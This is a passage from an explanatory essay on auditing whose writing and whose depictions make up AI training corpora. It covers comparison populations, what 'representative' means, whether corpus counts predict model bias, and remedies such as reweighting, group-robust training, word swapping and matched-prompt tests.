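| People who publish web pages in it | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 1.2 |

Older people's share of the text is about a quarter of their share of the language's speakers, but slightly larger than their share of the people who publish in it. The critic and the developer could each cite a different row, and both would have the arithmetic right.

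The choice of comparison population should depend on the question. Residents are the natural comparison for a model that will answer questions about public services. Internet users are the natural comparison for a commercial chatbot if the company doesn't know who its customers are. Speakers of the language matter for a model meant to handle the language as the whole community uses it. Comparing the corpus with people who publish web pages is the fairest test of the corpus builders, since they could only collect published pages.

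But the comparison with publishers does not account for whatever keeps older people from publishing, such as websites that are hard to use with poor eyesight. It therefore helps to report the rows for speakers and publishers together. Older people's share falls from 25% of speakers to 5% of publishers before any crawling, and does not fall further in the corpus. This suggests helping more older people to publish, or collecting their writing in other ways, rather than changing a filter.

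Two practical problems remain. The table counts people, but the 6% is a share of pages, so a few prolific pensioners could have written much of it. A census counts residents and often speakers of each language, but no register lists the people who publish web pages, so the row for web publishers, which best tests the builders, is the hardest to fill in.

The same difficulty affects comparisons by language. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes on their answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts but only 25.9% of internet users, a figure the paper attributes to the International Telecommunication Union. By that standard, English has about three times its share of the prompts. However, people whose first language is Hindi may write to a chatbot in English, and 76.3% might be unremarkable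 compared with the languages the site's own visitors speak.

### What "representative" means

People often summarise such comparisons by calling a dataset representative or unrepresentative. Chasalow and Levy (2021) show in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that "representative" has several meanings. It can mean that something is typical, that a sample matches a population's proportions, or that a sample covers every relevant group well enough to support conclusions about each. A corpus in which older people wrote 6% of the pages might not match the population's proportions but still cover older people's writing well, if those pages are varied and numerous.

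A count can also overstate how well a dataset covers a region. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024 to test models, contains 128 questions about Colombia. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and traced these to one contributor. The Colombian questions raise the Global South's share of the set from 5.4% to 8.4% but add very little coverage of the region.

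Statisticians have also used "representative" to describe a method of selection. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman argued that a sample could be deliberately lopsided if the selection method allowed sound estimates. Survey researchers now record each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. Nobody knows the chance that a particular web page had of entering Common Crawl and surviving the filters, so researchers can't use weights to correct a web corpus in the same way.

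No sample can match a population in every respect, because matching on age doesn't guarantee a match on region, income or religion, let alone on every combination of them. Somebody has to choose which attributes count, and that choice can exclude people. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers chose the city to be "as representative as possible" of American life, but they left its Black residents out of their results. An auditor who calls a corpus representative should therefore say which population it represents, and in which respects.

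Even a sample that matches the population can be a poor guide to fair treatment. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two thirds of the standard benefit, and justified this with statistics that showed higher death rates. Opponents replied that figures from a period so close to slavery could not predict the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of death rates. A corpus that exactly matched today's workforce would teach a model that most carpenters are men, which is accurate but may be unwelcome in a program that screens applicants.

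### When a proportional share is too little

Proportional sampling gives a small group little text, and a model may then perform worse for people in that group. Chasalow and Levy cite a proposal for datasets that represent every group of users equally, which could mean giving small groups a much larger share of the dataset than they have of the population.

When a model learns a language or dialect, the amount of text probably matters more than its share of the corpus. If 0.1% of a corpus is in a certain dialect, a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 10 million tokens of it, and a corpus of 6 trillion contains 6 billion. A model might learn the dialect well from the larger corpus and badly from the smaller one, though an audit would report the same share for both. How much text a model needs is uncertain, but it surely depends on how much the dialect differs from the rest of the corpus.

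Yang offers some evidence that AAL needs its own training text. During training, each document shifts the model's parameters in some direction. Yang compared the shifts from the same problem in standard English and in AAL, and found them less alike than the shifts from two unrelated documents in standard English. A model may therefore transfer less of what it learns from standard English to AAL than the similarity of the two varieties would suggest. This supports giving AAL more than a proportional share of the training data, but it doesn't show that more text would close the performance gap, which Yang found at every stage from splitting text into tokens to the final answer.

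The kind of text matters as well. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) gives models extra training on Québec French while varying the balance of formal and informal writing and leaving out one genre at a time. Some sources had less text than planned, and the researchers chose not to repeat it. Corpus builders who want more text from a small group will face the same shortage. They can repeat the pages they have, collect new ones, or fill the gap with whatever other text is plentiful.

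A proportional share is a more sensible aim when the concern is whose experiences and opinions a model learns about. Even then, it does not guarantee that the model will treat a group well.

### From corpus counts to model behaviour

One recent audit casts doubt on whether corpus counts predict a model's behaviour at all. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, studied a 2019 model trained on clinical notes from a Boston hospital to predict missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and hid a word such as "refused". Soetan then measured whether the model gave that word a higher or lower probability than when the patient was described as a white man, and compared the direction of each difference with how often the word appeared in notes about each group.

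Of the model's 32 statistically significant associations, 21 contradicted the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the model itself generates most of these associations and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

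The evidence is weaker than the total suggests. The published tables list only 17 significant associations. A reader can check 16 of these against the published word frequencies, which are broken down by race but not by gender. At least 13 contradict the notes, but seven of the 13 would agree with them if one word had appeared once more or once less. The rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of about 4.17, so a rate of 4.17 probably means a single occurrence. By the same reasoning, "agitated" appeared once in the notes about Hispanic patients, about six times in those about Black patients and never in those about Asian patients.

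ClinicalBERT began as BERT, which had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, so an association that contradicts the hospital's notes may come from that earlier text. The audit shows that counts in one part of a model's training data can be a poor guide to its behaviour. It doesn't establish that training data matters little, and its findings may not apply to web pages, which are very different from one hospital's clinical notes.

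Other studies have found a strong link between training data and model behaviour. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", they calculated how often it accompanied images of women rather than men. These figures predicted 60% to 70% of the variation between words in the gender bias of two kinds of model, one that matches images with captions and one that generates images. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

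For text, Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with OLMo 7B, a 2024 model trained on it. The average occupation was split 75 to 25 between the genders in the corpus, and 85 to 15 in the model's output before any further training. The model thus reproduced and exaggerated the imbalance in its data. Two versions with further training wrote about women more often, and one of them over-represented women in most occupations.

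Later training can substantially change how often a model writes about women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used prompts that didn't specify gender to have OLMo 3, a newer model from the same developer, write about workers in 15 occupations. The odds that the worker was a woman rose with each of three stages of later training, to 2.31, 2.77 and finally 3.14 times the odds for the original model. If the original model had written about women half the time, the final one would do so 76% of the time.

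The counts in the data for the first of these stages don't explain the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Yet the model still ranked occupations much as one would expect, with carpenters least likely to be women and secretaries most likely. Gadhia and colleagues compared the results with US employment figures, but said those figures were not a target.

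Corpus counts therefore seem useful for predicting which occupations a model will associate more strongly with women, but much less useful for predicting how often it will write about women overall. Even predictions about occupations can fail for individual words. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studied models that translate speech into languages where many nouns have masculine and feminine forms. The training data was mostly masculine, and the feminine form was the rarer one for most nouns. In 173 of the 197 cases where one model produced a feminine form in Spanish, that form was the rarer one in the data. The high proportion is unsurprising given the training data, but it shows that the model was not simply copying the more common gender for each noun.

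All these studies count the people that texts or images depict, or the words that describe them. None tests whether a model serves women better when women wrote more of its training text. The best evidence for a link between data and behaviour therefore supports auditing how a corpus depicts people, which is the easiest kind of audit to do. It provides little information about whether each group's share of authors, which is hard to measure, affects behaviour.

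### Remedies that need group labels

Reweighting gives a group's pages more influence in training, often by including them more than once. If builders choose those pages with a proxy, they also give extra weight to pages it wrongly flags, and none to the group's pages it misses. With the earlier proxy for a group that wrote 1% of a corpus, including every flagged page twice raises the group's share to only 1.7%, because six sevenths of the added pages are by others. Repeating the pages that the Twitter dialect classifier flags would add lyrics, lists of artists and advertisements along with ordinary AAL.

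Group-robust training changes the goal of training instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all documents. Suppose a group wrote 5% of the text and the model's prediction error is 3.0 on the group's text and 2.0 on everyone else's, for an average of 2.05. An adjustment that changes these errors to 3.5 and 1.9 would lower the average to 1.98, so ordinary training would favour it. Group-robust training minimises the highest error of any group, so it would not favour the adjustment.

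This method needs a group label for each training document, and poor labels can hide a group's high error. If only 14% of the flagged pages really belong to the group, the error on flagged pages would be about 2.14 instead of 3.0, and training would do little to reduce it. Even with correct labels, a group's text may be hard to predict because it contains many usernames or product codes. Training would then focus on text that has little to do with how well the model serves the group.

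### Remedies that work without them

Swapping gendered words doesn't require knowing who wrote the text. In 2022, Meta AI trained a model to rewrite text for a different gender, race or age group, for example by changing "Women like to shop" to "Men like to shop". Training on both versions should weaken the association between women and shopping. The rewritten text can be false, for example if it changes the gender of a historical figure.

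Swapping also leaves other cues in place. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on sentences that mentioned a stereotypically female concept without connecting it to the person described. The models identified the person as female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a control sentence. A corpus with equal numbers of "he" and "she" could still teach such associations if words like "knitting" appeared mostly near other words that suggest women.

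Robust training without group labels gives more weight to documents on which the model does badly. This could help speakers of AAL, since models predict AAL less accurately than standard English. But models also do badly on garbled text, tables of part numbers and pages in several languages. The groups that an algorithm finds this way may not match any social group, and lower error on them would not be evidence that the model had become fairer to anyone. To find out who had benefited, the developer would still need group labels, though only for a test set.

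The remaining option is to test the finished model with prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. This fixes nothing by itself, but it directly measures whether the model treats the prompts differently. Corpus counts give only indirect evidence of that. Yang gave recent models, including GPT-5.5, about 300 reasoning problems in both standard English and AAL. Every model family did worse on the AAL versions. In an older example, Su, Lou and colleagues (*SPAGBias*, 2026) asked GPT-4 for very short stories about a man or a woman in the same 62 places, such as a kitchen or a garage. Words like "gray" and "lonely" were more typical of the stories about men.

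Matched prompts are useful for comparing dialects only to the extent that they have the same meaning. When Yang checked a separate set of tweets in AAL against their standard English rewrites, a program that measures similarity in meaning scored them 0.92 on average, where 1 means identical. That was slightly below the score for text with some of its letters swapped, so a few of the rewrites may have changed the meaning as well as the dialect.

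A test of the finished model also can't show which stage of training introduced a difference. Gadhia and colleagues prompted OLMo 3 with pairs of profiles that differed only in gender, and found that later training added much more variety to the stories about men than to the stories about women. They could trace this only because Ai2 had released a version of the model from each stage, whereas most companies release only the final one.

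Matched prompts cover only the differences someone thought to test, which is their main weakness. The retired nurse writes standard English and rarely mentions her gender, so prompts that vary dialect or pronouns would not reveal whether a model misunderstands how a 71-year-old describes a painful knee. Finding that out would require asking older people to use the model and checking the answers they get.
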